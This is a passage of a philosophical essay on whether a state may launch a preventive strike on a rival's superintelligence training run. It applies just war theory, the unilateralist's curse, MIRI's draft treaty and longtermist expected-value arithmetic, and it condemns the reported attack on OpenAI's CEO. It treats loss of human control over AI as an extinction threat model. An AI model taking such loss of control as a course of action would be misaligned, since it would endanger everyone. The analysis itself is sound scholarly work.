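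The larger question is whether the next project will be safer or more dangerous than B's. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung give some reason to fear that it would be more dangerous in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026). They argue that a country racing to superintelligence risks losing the race, provoking a war, and causing humanity to lose control of the AI. They think the last risk is the gravest, and that racing increases it because building AI without regard for safety is faster and easier, and because rivals become secretive, spend less on safety research and stop cooperating on it. They don't think China is clearly racing now, but they warn that it might start if it comes to believe that the United States is.

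Bombing a government's data centre is likely to convince it that it is in a race. After a raid, B's leaders might decide that only their own superintelligence could protect them from another, and other countries might conclude the same. If this raised the danger from the next project from 10% to 12.5%, the strike would avert no deaths, because an 80% chance of a 12.5% risk is a 10% risk, the same as A faced before. But if researchers used the delay to halve the danger of the next project, the strike would avert about 250 million expected deaths if A is certain the alarm is true, and 67 million if A is 27% sure. Anyone who supports a strike to gain time should therefore be able to say who will use that time, and for what. A strike followed by an agreement between the main countries to limit AI would be much easier to defend than one followed by a race.

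The 80% chance of another project may also be too low. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most were probably nowhere near superintelligence. But as the computing power needed keeps falling, more of them may be able to build it without a large data centre that an attacker could bomb.

Rendall and colleagues give reasons both for and against expecting war. Many policymakers regard superintelligence as science fiction and so have little reason to attack. It is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. Yet the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and a government might do so again, particularly if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. A race might also tempt nuclear powers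 to let computers make some decisions about launching weapons, which would leave people less time to correct a mistake in a crisis. If B had done this, A's raid would be even more dangerous.

Rendall and colleagues also suggest a less harmful alternative to bombing. No country wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence, so a state that finds a way to make AI safer has good reason to share it. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. If the alarm is true and sharing A's safety research with B reduced the danger of the run from 10% to 9%, this would avert 83 million expected deaths, as many as the strike would, without killing anybody. B might refuse the help or ignore it, but A could find out within weeks.

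### Common mistakes in the calculation

If the 2% chance of nuclear war is included, the raid saves at best about two people for every one it kills, and at worst fewer than one. People who argue for a strike often count only the deaths on site, which here means 200 deaths against 83 million lives saved, or about 400,000 saved for every one lost.

Planners can easily make the mistake of ignoring retaliation, because they know their own aircraft and targets far better than the other side's options. B may not be able to beat A's air force, but it can attack A's allies, shipping or companies, as Iran did when it hit Amazon's data centres. A country that depends on its own AI industry has many data centres, so it should be particularly worried about bombing them becoming a practice.

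The estimate should also allow for the chance that the project would have failed without an attack. Large engineering projects run late, exceed their budgets and fail, and B's engineers might spend a year on the training run and produce a model no better than its predecessors. A's 10% may or may not account for this. If its experts meant that a finished superintelligence would have a 10% chance of killing everyone, and only half of such runs would produce one, the strike averts about 41 million expected deaths rather than 83 million, even if A is right about what B is trying to build. A minister should ask the experts whether their 10% already includes the chance that the run fails before she uses it.

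## Asking who may decide and whether others could claim the same right

Even if State A's figures favoured a strike, its government might lack the authority to order one, or might order it for the wrong purpose. Legitimate authority and right intention matter more here than in most wars, because several states could reach A's conclusion about the same data centre, and some may be building the same technology. Modern writers often treat both requirements as formalities because most wars have a recognisable government behind them.

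Aquinas argued that a private person may not start a war because he can take his complaint to a court, whereas a ruler has no court above him. This explains why governments may do things that citizens may not. It also implies that a government has less right to act alone when some fair body could hear its case.

A few philosophers, including Cécile Fabre, would drop the requirement of legitimate authority, because a persecuted minority may have good reason to fight and no state to fight for it. That is a fair point about people whose own government is killing them, but A's strike would impose a 2% risk of nuclear war, much of it on people in other countries, and A's parliament can speak at most for A's own citizens.

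### Why the argument gives private people no licence

At about four in the morning on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set a gate on fire. Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reported that prosecutors had charged a man with attempted murder. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the accused, a 20-year-old, then struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police say he was carrying a document that called for killing AI executives and investors. Henrys' *Man charged with attempted murder after Molotov cocktail thrown at home* notes that one section was about "our impending extinction".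 These are allegations, and the case had not come to trial in July, when a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

The attack raised the question of what warning about extinction commits people to. Fox LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* reports that PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute, two groups critical of AI development, condemned the violence. The accused had been active on PauseAI's online forum two years earlier. Altman wrote that fear about AI is justified, but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

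Both groups might seem inconsistent. If an executive who recklessly approves a dangerous run is more responsible than the canteen cook, why consider a raid that kills the cook but condemn an attack on the executive?

The main answer is that a person is liable only to force necessary to avert the danger. Killing a chief executive leaves the company with its engineers, chips, models and money, and the board can appoint a successor within days. The killing would not avert the danger, so the executive is not liable to be killed, whatever he has approved. A private attacker also has alternatives, such as voting, campaigning, publishing, suing or helping to write a law. These are slow, but A has to try slow alternatives too.

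A private attacker also has no inspectors, no intelligence service and nobody whose job is to challenge his judgment. Voters can remove a minister who orders a bad strike, and an inquiry can question her under oath, but nobody appointed the private attacker or can dismiss him. Private people may sometimes use force without permission, for example against a gunman who is shooting into a crowd before the police arrive, but an executive asleep at home is not carrying out an attack like that. So it is consistent to think that a state might be right to strike in some extreme case and that private violence against AI companies is wrong.

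### Luban on a rule for every frightened state

Governments also get frightened, and David Luban asks in "Preventive War" (2004) what would happen if all of the nearly 200 governments had a right to preventive war. He thinks the rule against striking first deserves support mainly because it prevents wars, and only secondarily, if at all, because it protects state sovereignty.

His argument is a form of rule consequentialism, which judges an act by the rule it follows and the rule by what would happen if people generally accepted it. A driver who sees an empty road at night could safely ignore a red light. But a rule that let drivers ignore red lights whenever they thought the road was empty would kill people, because some drivers would be wrong about the road being empty.

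A general rule permitting preventive war would create some of the dangers it is supposed to remove. Suppose A and B are rivals and neither plans to attack. If both accept the rule, B knows that A may strike as soon as A becomes afraid. This makes A more dangerous to B, which gives B a reason to strike first under the same rule. A can foresee this, so it also has a reason to strike first. Leaders also tend to exaggerate threats, so some would attack neighbours who were never going to attack them. Luban concludes that the general rule would make war far too common.

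A critic may ask why A should obey a rule when breaking it would do more good. One reply is that the rule is meant to restrain leaders who are sure they face an exception. A's strike would also be public, so other governments would cite it to justify their own. A secret cyberattack would set less of a precedent, but if states generally accepted secret sabotage, they would start to blame each other for ordinary fires and power failures.

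Luban allows an exception for rogue states, by which he means militaristic states with an ideology that favours violence, a record of acting on it, and a growing ability to do serious harm. Few states fit this description, so the narrower rule would permit few wars. According to the abstract of a partial Russian translation, Luban (2016), the doctrine does not allow a state to strike to protect its economic interest in a rising standard of living. It also excludes threats whose gravity does not depend on the target's intentional actions, since including them would justify too many wars.

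The economic exclusion rules out most attacks over a loss of rank. The other exclusion probably also rules out attacks over a loss of control, because B's leaders would start the run intentionally but the catastrophe would come from a system doing what they never intended. A defender of A could argue that starting the run intentionally is enough. But B has no record of violence, so it isn't a rogue state either way. The exception best fits a state that seeks domination and is already known for attacking others.

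Henry Shue (2005), another philosopher, thinks Luban concedes too much. He reads Luban as largely defending the Bush administration's policy, and asks whether announcing that one will strike first makes the world safer or more dangerous for the United States. That reading seems harsh, since Luban rejects the general doctrine. But Shue is right to worry about Luban's exception, because a government that wants a war can call its enemy a rogue state, as American officials did with Iraq. McMahan's problem about unaware soldiers also remains, since a government's violent record doesn't make its new conscripts liable to attack.

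The exception may also be too narrow for AI, because a peaceful, well-governed country could build a system that kills everyone. A different exception could cover this case, for example by permitting strikes on a project that exceeds a publicly agreed size and whose owners refuse inspection. Anyone applying Luban's method would then ask how many projects would meet that description, and how often governments would wrongly think that one did.

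### Whether B could strike A's project

Governments already worry about arguments that others can turn against them. Buchanan and Keohane observe in *The Preventive Use of Force* that members of the World Trade Organization are reluctant to defend their practices with legal arguments that other states could later use to justify protectionism.

The same test applies to A. Suppose A also has a large training run scheduled, and B's scientists think it has a 10% chance of killing everyone. The figures in the table then apply to a strike by B. If A's argument is good, so is B's, and A's ministers must accept that B may bomb 200 people at work in A. If both strike, about 400 people die on site, and the chance of nuclear war is about 4%, treating the two risks as independent. Similarly, if American officials may work out when to stop China from building AGI, as Stokes proposes, Chinese officials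 may do the same about the United States.

A can pass the test by pointing to a real difference between the projects, but outsiders must be able to check it. It would be enough if A had stopped its own large training runs, or if independent experts had tested A's safety methods and found them much better than B's. A's belief that its own engineers are careful isn't enough, because B believes the same of its engineers.

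B might even have the stronger claim to strike first. Once A has announced its policy and armed its bombers, it has shown an intent to injure B and is actively preparing to do so, and B's risk grows with every day it waits. These are Walzer's three conditions for a first strike, and A cannot meet them against B's data centre. A might answer that B has no right to defend a project that endangers everyone, just as a gunman may not shoot a policeman in self-defence. That is correct if the project does endanger everyone, but after a single warning sign, A itself thinks there is a 73% chance that it is harmless.

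Reversing the two states' roles exposes an inconsistency but doesn't show how to resolve it. Perhaps neither state may strike, or both should halt. Yudkowsky's proposal passes the test because the halt he proposes would also apply to the United States. Passing doesn't make the proposal right, since two reckless governments could also pass by agreeing that each may bomb the other.

### What a racing state can honestly intend

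Right intention concerns what an attacker is trying to achieve, not how its leaders feel. A minister may enjoy humiliating a rival and still aim only to remove a danger. A's aim matters because it will affect what A does after the first bombs fall. A may stop once the project has stopped, or it may go on to bomb laboratories that merely compete with its own companies. This is a reason to consider A's aim even if intentions don't affect whether an act is right. Some philosophers suspect they don't, since a surgeon who operates for the money can save the patient just as well.

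Suppose A fears a loss of control but is racing to build the same kind of system as B. A might say it is racing only because B is. If so, a successful strike on B's project would remove that reason, and A should then stop. Continuing would cast doubt on A's stated aim. It would also make the strike less useful, because A's own project may then be the one most likely to create the same danger.

A could instead argue that its system would be much safer, say with a 2% chance of catastrophe rather than 10%. Then it could sincerely want to finish first for everyone's sake. It would still have to explain why it didn't offer B its safety methods, and why anyone should believe a figure that favours its own companies.

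The answer is different if A fears domination. A country may prevent an invasion without giving up its own army, so A can try to stop B from subjugating it and still build AI for its own defence. Hendrycks and his co-authors can therefore consistently want states to deter a rival's bid for dominance and to strengthen themselves with AI. But if A destroys the only competing project and continues its own, it may soon be able to dominate B. A could help show that it wants safety from domination rather than the power to dominate by offering equal limits on both countries. If A would refuse such limits even with reliable inspections, its stated intention is hard to believe.

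### The unilateralist's curse

Honest states with good intentions can still strike too often. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) examine situations in which any member of a group can act alone and affect everyone. Each member judges the action separately and goes ahead if it seems good for the world. Some overestimate its value and others underestimate it, but the action happens if the most optimistic member thinks it is good.

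If each of *N* members of a group has a probability *p* of wrongly deciding to act, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. Suppose five states can bomb B's data centre, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to do so. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 59%, so the chance of a mistaken strike is about 41%. With ten states it is about 65%. The same calculation gives a reason to forbid private violence. If a million people are afraid, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly deciding to kill, the chance that at least one of them tries is about 63%.

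The curse arises even when actors are unselfish and share no bias towards action. Bostrom and his colleagues assume that errors are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic, but pessimists cannot cancel an optimist's mistake, because nobody can undo a bombing.

Voting helps a great deal. Suppose each of the five states also recognises a truly dangerous project 90% of the time:

| Who must favour the strike | Chance that they strike a harmless project | Chance that they strike a dangerous project |
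|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 41% | over 99.9% |
| At least three of the five | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| All five | 0.001% | 59% |

A majority vote prevents nearly all the mistaken strikes and hardly ever blocks a correct one, while a unanimity rule blocks about four correct strikes in ten. Bostrom and colleagues treat this blocking as the same curse in reverse and give the example of the UN Security Council, where one permanent member can veto what all the others want. The majority result assumes that the governments make errors independently. If all five rely on the same defector, a vote adds almost nothing, because they may all be wrong together.

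Bostrom and his colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which each member should become less willing to act alone. Members can share their evidence and reasoning, hold a vote, or defer to an existing institution. If they can't communicate, each can imagine how the others would vote. Their slogan, "comply in action, defy in thought", means that A can defer while keeping its own opinion of B's project.

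They also suggest that a member who alone wants to act should consider why the others don't. The winner of an auction has often overpaid, because everyone else thought the item was worth less. Similarly, if four other governments have seen similar evidence about B's data centre and none wants to bomb it, that is some evidence that A, which is ready to, has overestimated the danger. In one of their examples, a person who is the only one able to act should do so whenever they estimate that the action's value is above zero. If four people can act, each should do so only if their estimate is above zero by at least about the size of a typical error in such estimates.

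History gives some reason to doubt this advice. Bostrom and his colleagues admit that many people who defied their contemporaries seem to have done good, such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a critical forum post, emphasises this admission. Governments that already fear nuclear retaliation may also be so cautious that each has much less than a 10% chance of wrongly attacking. But a mistaken leak usually does less damage than a mistaken raid, and the people it harms can often respond.

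A could also apply the formula to building AI. If five projects could each create an uncontrollable system, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is again 41%. This is a good argument for deciding together whether any project may go ahead, but it doesn't support letting A decide alone to bomb a project.

### Buchanan and Keohane on answering for an attack

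Under Buchanan and Keohane's proposal, a state that wants to strike first signs a contract with a diverse group of states. It presents its evidence to the Security Council and agrees in advance that an impartial body will examine the case after the attack.

That body would check whether the state's claims were accurate and its use of force proportionate. If the attack turned out to be unjustified, the state would face penalties. States that opposed a justified attack could face them too, so no government could block action without risking a penalty. Since a powerful attacker might refuse to pay compensation, Buchanan and Keohane suggest making it deposit the money beforehand, as Iran and the United States did in settling the hostage crisis in 1981. They also suggest treating votes on the review as procedural, because permanent members cannot veto procedural votes.

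If the Security Council refused, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies, which would hold its own hearings and reviews. A government might accept these procedures partly to gain other countries' support. Buchanan and Keohane note that other countries paid about 80% of the cost of the 1991 Gulf War, which the council had approved. In late 2003 the United States was paying over 80% of the cost of the Iraq War, which the council had not approved.

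State A has six months, which is enough time for a hearing. At a hearing, B could reply to the evidence, and other countries could notice if several reports came from one source. But A would lose the advantage of surprise, and B might move its chips. Buchanan and Keohane accept that waiting for better evidence can make action harder. They point out that Britain and France had better reason to see Germany as a threat in 1939 than in 1936, but averting the threat would also have been harder by then.

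The later review would work less well for AI than for Iraq. Investigators might establish whether B was preparing the kind of run that A described, but they could only judge whether A's experts had reasoned well about the danger of the finished system. Penalties for wrongly opposing a strike would be useless if the mistake led to extinction. If several projects each completed a run with a real 10% risk and no disaster followed, the luck of the states that had opposed strikes might be mistaken for good judgment.

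The coalition of democracies is the weakest part of the proposal. Buchanan and Keohane quote the political scientist Inis Claude, who compared the veto to a fuse in an electrical circuit. It is meant to stop the Security Council from acting when great powers clash, because enforcing the Council's decisions might mean a war between them. If B had nuclear weapons and a veto, the coalition would bypass the veto in the case where it matters most. Banta (2018) counts the plan among the most sophisticated proposals for "cosmopolitan preventive war", an approach he criticises.

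Buchanan and Keohane later became sceptical of letting a democratic coalition authorise force. For humanitarian crises and attacks on democracy, they preferred agreements in which a country chooses in advance which states may intervene on its territory, and under what conditions. A country could make a similar agreement about AI, allowing named states to disable its data centres if it secretly breaks a limit. That would settle the problem of consent for countries that join, but B hasn't joined any such agreement.

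### Article XII of MIRI's draft agreement

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI is more specific about AI. Article XII permits "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage and the seizure of chips to military attacks on AI hardware. They may target a state or a private group, inside or outside the agreement. Any member state may act if it has credible evidence that someone is carrying out, or imminently intends to carry out, forbidden activities aimed at building or using superintelligence. "Imminently" describes when the activity will start, so the article could permit a preventive attack long before any harm is imminent.

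The action must be necessary and proportionate, and force is a last resort because it does harm and may escalate. Members must normally try other measures first, such as trade or economic sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council, but they may skip these in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". Nobody may use an attack as a pretext to take territory or resources or to overthrow a government. This rule lets others check for right intention, since they can observe an occupation more easily than a motive.

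The attacker must also publish its targets and its conditions for stopping, either at the start or as soon as security permits. It must stop if the coalition certifies that the activity has ended, or if the owners verifiably surrender or destroy the chips. The other members promise not to retaliate, and an Executive Council reviews each action. The attacker should minimise harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". This gives little protection to the 200 people in B's data centre. A stricter rule could require a warning unless it would let the project escape.

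Numerical limits would make some disputes easier to settle. The agreement bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, slightly less than developers used for models near the frontier in August 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s, a powerful type of chip, could do a hundredth of that in about a week. At that rate, 100,000 H100s would pass the limit in less than three hours. Inspectors could find a breach of the limit without knowing B's intentions, although whether the activity is aimed at superintelligence also matters under Article XII.

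Its main weakness is that a single member may decide to strike, and the council reviews the decision only afterwards. If five members can each reach B's data centre, the agreement does little to reduce the unilateralist's curse. Another article of the agreement sets short deadlines for disputes. An accused member must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Scher and colleagues hope this is fast enough for members to wait for a ruling before they use force, but they concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it considers necessary for its security. The exception for urgent cases also lets the state that wants to attack decide whether the case is urgent.

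### A council of the two main builders

The Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, which are also the leading builders of AI. Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement can work without them and that a small council can respond quickly. Both claims are probably true, but they don't show that the council would be fair.

The plan is better than a cartel in one respect, because its limits on training also bind the two leaders. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would give up its lead under it. The plan would let any member take Protective Action against an American or Chinese data centre, but hardly any country except the other leader would dare to.

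A smaller country such as India would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors for a medium-sized training run. A challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected secret site, needs the council's consensus, so while the United States and China are the only members, either could block an inspection of its own site. The two countries would watch each other in other ways, and both would have inspectors at monitored runs, but India would have to trust them to report honestly on themselves. If either country carried out a Protective Action, it would also sit on the council that reviews the action.

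Countries outside the agreement can also object that they never consented to it. Consent isn't always necessary, since someone who sees a man playing Russian roulette on a sleeping neighbour doesn't need the man's permission to stop him. But if the members don't need an outsider's consent, their right to stop it comes from the danger it poses, and they have to prove that danger just as they would without a treaty. The members' promise not to retaliate doesn't bind outsiders either, so the agreement by itself would do little to reduce the risk that a strike on an outsider leads to war.

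An agreement can still give outsiders fair warning of the limits and a hearing by someone other than the attacker. Article XII would do this better if it required Buchanan and Keohane's hearing before an attack. The panel could include countries that have no leading AI project and would suffer from either a nuclear war or a loss of control over AI. A majority would need to approve a strike, with a shorter procedure for emergencies, and the attacker would deposit money to compensate victims if the review went against it.

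The invented case has no such panel, and A would be acting on its own authority. It could still put its case to several uninvolved governments, promise to accept the same limits as B, and hold back if most of those governments advised against a strike.

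## Asking whether a risk of extinction can override the presumption against preventive war

As things stand, State A's strike fails several criteria. It isn't a last resort, A is only 27% sure of what B is building, and no one but A has approved it. An official in A might admit all this and say that it can't matter when the alternative is everyone's death. She would be claiming that a large enough danger justifies a strike even if the strike fails one or more criteria.

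A risk of extinction can't override every just war criterion. If an inspection would avert the danger, the risk is a reason to inspect rather than bomb. If a raid would cause more expected deaths than it prevents, that calculation already includes the size of the danger, so the attacker can't count it again. The severity of extinction also doesn't make the site more likely to be dangerous.

If the size of the danger can override any of the just war criteria, it can override only those that protect people even when attacking them would do good. These criteria require that someone has become liable to attack, that a proper authority makes the decision, and that the threat is more than a distant possibility. The question is therefore whether an attacker may kill people who have done nothing to lose their rights when the attack is necessary and would prevent much more harm than it causes.

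### Britain in 1940

Walzer gives the best-known argument for an exception. He argues that a state may break ordinary moral limits in war in a "supreme emergency," when the danger is near and terrible enough. He took the phrase from Winston Churchill, who used it in 1939 to argue for mining the waters of neutral Norway, through which Germany shipped iron ore. Walzer thinks Churchill was exaggerating, but he also thinks Britain did face a supreme emergency a year later.

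After France fell in June 1940, Britain could attack Germany only with bombers. They could fly effectively only at night, and a study in 1941 found that of the planes that reached their target, only a third dropped their bombs within five miles of it. The bombers could not reliably hit anything smaller than a fairly large city. In late 1940 the air force began to aim at city centres, and by 1942 its main targets were working-class districts. The bombing killed about 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians.

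Walzer allows the rule against killing civilians to be broken only if the danger is both close and far worse than an ordinary defeat. Losing a province or paying reparations isn't bad enough, even when defeat is close. A Nazi victory was, because it would have meant the enslavement and massacre of entire peoples. Walzer thinks Britain met both conditions from the summer of 1940 to the summer of 1942, provided that its chance of defeating Germany would have been far lower without the bombing.

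Walzer doesn't think the emergency made the bombing innocent. The civilians kept their rights, and a leader who orders such raids has to accept that he is committing a crime. The permission also ends when the emergency does. In July 1942 Churchill wrote that there were now other ways to win, since the Soviet Union and the United States had joined the war, but the raids continued until 1945. Most of the civilian deaths came after the emergency had passed, and Walzer condemns that part of the campaign.

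The philosopher Brian Orend thinks a supreme emergency can excuse such acts but not justify them, as duress excuses a bank clerk who opens the safe at gunpoint. An excuse would reduce the blame on A's ministers, but it wouldn't give them a reason to order the raid, or other countries a reason to help.

Hendrickson's *In Defense of Realism* objects that the exception is much the same as the old doctrine of necessity, which lets a state do whatever its survival requires. Walzer admits it, though more reluctantly than realists do. Hendrickson does not object to the doctrine itself, but he warns that governments tend to abuse it by treating any loss of security as a threat to their survival. A government that fears losing its lead in AI could easily make this mistake.

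### Carrying the exception over to the start of a war

Walzer developed the exception for a country already fighting a just war against an aggressor. It lets that country fight in ways that are otherwise forbidden. State A, however, wants to start the fighting against a state that has attacked nobody.

But Norway had not attacked anyone either. Walzer thinks Britain was wrong to mine Norwegian waters in April 1940, partly because it acted too soon, yet he concedes that in a real supreme emergency it may be necessary "to hack one's way through" a neutral country. So his exception can cover force against a state that has done no wrong, at least during a war with someone else. It would also be odd to let Britain deliberately burn down working-class districts but never let A carry out a raid that kills 200 people as a side effect. If a disaster is terrible and close enough, the exception should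 also apply to starting a war.

The mining of Norwegian waters is a bad precedent for A for another reason. British leaders had argued about the plan for months without hiding it from German agents. Germany invaded Norway the day after the British laid the mines and kept its supply of ore for the rest of the war.

Extinction is clearly serious enough to count as a supreme emergency, but it is less clear that the danger from A is close. The run is six months away, and nobody knows whether or when a disaster would follow. The last-window argument implies that a danger without a date could still count as close once the last chance to prevent it had arrived, which seems right.

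A would still have trouble showing that the strike would make enough difference. Walzer describes the British decision as a wager, and he assumes that without the bombing, the chance of defeating Germany would have been "radically reduced". Even if B's run is what A fears, the strike reduces the chance of extinction only from 10% to 9%. If the chance of extinction were 95% and a strike would eliminate most of it, A's position would be much more like Britain's.

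A state also gets no special permission from an emergency that it is causing. American officials defended the bombing of Hiroshima by saying it prevented a much greater slaughter. Walzer replies that the Americans were threatening that slaughter themselves, because they insisted on unconditional surrender, and that they owed the Japanese an attempt to negotiate first. Similarly, if B is racing to build superintelligence only because A is, A has to offer to stop before it can claim that it has no choice but to attack.

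*Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”* considers whether a country's enemies could also use the supreme emergency exception. John Rawls restricted it to states that respect human rights, so Britain could use it against Nazi Germany but not vice versa. But if State B also respects human rights, it could still claim an emergency of its own once State A had armed its bombers.

### Absolute bans, thresholds and rules of thumb

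Some people believe that a state may never attack people who aren't liable, whatever the consequences of not attacking. They argue that a right is worth little if it gives way whenever enough other people would benefit, and that governments planning a massacre can nearly always claim it will prevent some catastrophe. They also hold A responsible for what it does, but not for everything it fails to prevent. They would therefore blame B's leaders if B's system killed everyone, but would blame A for the deaths of the cooks if it bombed a canteen.

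Primoratz writes in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster* that some just war theorists treat the ban on killing civilians as absolute. An old Latin motto expresses this view as "let justice be done, though the world perish". Hegel objected that doing justice should not result in the world perishing. Extinction would make the motto literal, because everyone whose rights the ban protects would die too. It is very hard to believe that a raid that killed 200 people would be wrong if it were certain to save eight billion and nothing else could save them.

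A defender of the ban can reply that no government will ever be in that position, although many will think they are. That may well be true, but it justifies the ban by its good effects and doesn't show that the ban is right whatever its effects.

A less extreme position, called threshold deontology, is that rights may not be overridden for ordinary benefits but may be overridden to prevent a catastrophe. Walzer's supreme emergency is a version of it, and Primoratz defends a stricter one, in which only a "moral disaster" justifies overriding rights.

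An attack that passes the threshold is justified as the lesser evil, not because the people it kills are liable to attack. Suppose a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into a cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. He is permitted to do this, but he owes the owner compensation. A would also owe compensation to the families of the people it killed. And because those people would still have their rights, B might be entitled to shoot at A's bombers even if A was entitled to send them.

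The usual objection, that any threshold is arbitrary, isn't very worrying, because plenty of useful distinctions have vague edges. It's hard to explain why saving 1,001 people would justify killing an innocent person if saving 1,000 wouldn't. But nobody can say exactly how many hairs make a man not bald either, and some men clearly are bald. Similarly, eight billion deaths would be above any sensible threshold.

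What the threshold measures matters more. If it measured only the size of the possible disaster, A could bomb a project with a one-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction. The threshold should compare the deaths the attack prevents with all the innocent deaths it causes. Suppose A must save 1,000 people for every innocent person it kills. If the alarm is certainly true, the strike averts 83 million expected deaths, which is easily enough to justify 200 deaths on site. But the risk of nuclear war adds at least 40 million expected deaths, so A would have to save 40 billion people, about five times as many as are alive. The chance of a nuclear war that kills 2 billion people is one in 50 in the invented case, and it would have to be below about one in 24,000 to meet this threshold.

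Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, may treat the presumption against preventive war as a rule of thumb for saving lives. On this view, a government should be reluctant to start such a war because they usually turn out badly, but it should go ahead if the expected results are clearly better. Consequentialists can point out that it makes no difference to the dead whether a government killed them or let them die. Hendrickson is sympathetic to this way of weighing consequences. Walzer calls it a "godlike" and horrendous act to kill hundreds of thousands of civilians to save a probably larger number. Hendrickson answers that it would have been just as godlike to ignore what would happen if the Americans didn't drop the atomic bomb.

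The main danger of treating the presumption as a rule of thumb is that a frightened minister will put too much trust in her own calculation, which rests on guesses. Luban also objects that other governments would claim the same permission. But consequentialists aren't always the quickest to approve of war. With only one warning sign, they would reject A's strike because it would cause more expected deaths than it would prevent.

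The threshold view seems the most plausible of the three. It explains why A may not kill 200 people to save 201, and it doesn't require A to let everybody die rather than kill the 200.

### Whether saving B's people amounts to their consent

Extinction would also kill everyone in State B. A's officials may argue that the strike would protect B's people as much as their own, and that B's people therefore have little to complain about.

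This isn't true of the 200 people in the data centre, and it may not be true of B's other citizens either. If a nuclear war killed 80% of B's population, a 2% chance of war would raise an average citizen's risk of dying by 1.6 percentage points. The strike would lower her risk from the run by at most 1 point, so it would leave her in more danger even if A had been right about everything.

Even if the strike made a citizen of B safer, it wouldn't follow that she had agreed to it. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even to save her life. A can reply that the patient risks only herself, while B's run endangers everyone, so B's citizens can't have a veto. That is a good reply, but A then has to justify the attack by the danger to other people and can't claim to be doing what B's citizens want.

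It isn't clear who would have to consent to the run itself. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares the head of an AI company to a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening drawbridge to save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks his passengers first. Häggström accepts that asking everyone isn't possible for technology on this scale, because technological progress would stop if each person could veto any project that affected them. He wants well-informed voters to decide democratically instead. In the invented case, nobody has held such a vote on B's run or on A's strike.

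### Counting people who have not been born

Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated, on what he considered conservative assumptions, that 10<sup>16</sup> people could still live on Earth, over a million times as many as are alive now. If each of these possible lives counts as much as a present one, even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction is worth an enormous number of lives:

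| Reduction in the chance of extinction | Expected lives saved, present people only | Expected lives saved, with 10<sup>16</sup> future people |
|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | about 8 | 10 million |
| One in a million | about 8,300 | 10 billion |
| 1 percentage point (A's strike, if the alarm is certainly true) | 83 million | 100 trillion |

If extinction would prevent 10 quadrillion future lives, reducing its probability by one in a billion would be worth ten million lives, roughly the number of soldiers who died in the First World War. A reduction of one in a hundred million would be worth 100 million lives, more than the number of people who died in the Second World War. By this reasoning, almost any war would be justified if it made extinction even slightly less likely.

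A's decision is close if only present people count, but once future people are included, the 200 people on site hardly affect the calculation, and neither do the billions who might die in a nuclear war, unless the war ended humanity. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) argued that an all-out war between the United States and the Soviet Union might have permanently destroyed civilisation. But the 2% risk of nuclear war would cancel the benefit of A's strike only if a nuclear war had a 50% chance of ending humanity.

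The same arithmetic can also make the strike seem very wrong. Suppose the strike starts a race, and the danger from the next project rises from 10% to 13%. The total chance of extinction then rises from 10% to 10.2%, an expected loss of 20 trillion lives. Whether the strike saves or destroys trillions of expected lives depends on a small change in how carefully strangers will work some years from now, which A can't measure.

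In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What “longtermism” gets wrong about climate change* (2022), which criticises the view that protecting the long-term future is a central moral priority, the philosopher Peter Singer warns that seeing everything in terms of extinction could end up "justifying almost anything that increases our odds of surviving". Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* answers this kind of criticism by pointing out that analytic philosophers in general, not only longtermists, have always used repugnant thought experiments. That is a reasonable defence of discussing such reasoning in a seminar, but it would be less reassuring if a defence minister were using the reasoning to decide whether to attack.

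### Destroying Germany to stop one man

Häggström tested this reasoning in an earlier book, *Here Be Dragons* (2016). He imagined that the head of the CIA tells the American president that a madman somewhere in Germany is building a weapon to wipe out humanity. The man has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, and nobody knows who or where he is. A president who has accepted the argument about future people may decide to kill everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons, sacrificing about 84 million people to save an expected 10 billion.

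Häggström meant this as a warning against using the argument to make policy. A defender of the argument can reply that a nuclear attack on Germany would itself raise the risk of extinction by more than one in a million, which is very likely true. But then the attack would be wrong only because of its side effects, and most people think killing 84 million Germans would be wrong even without them.

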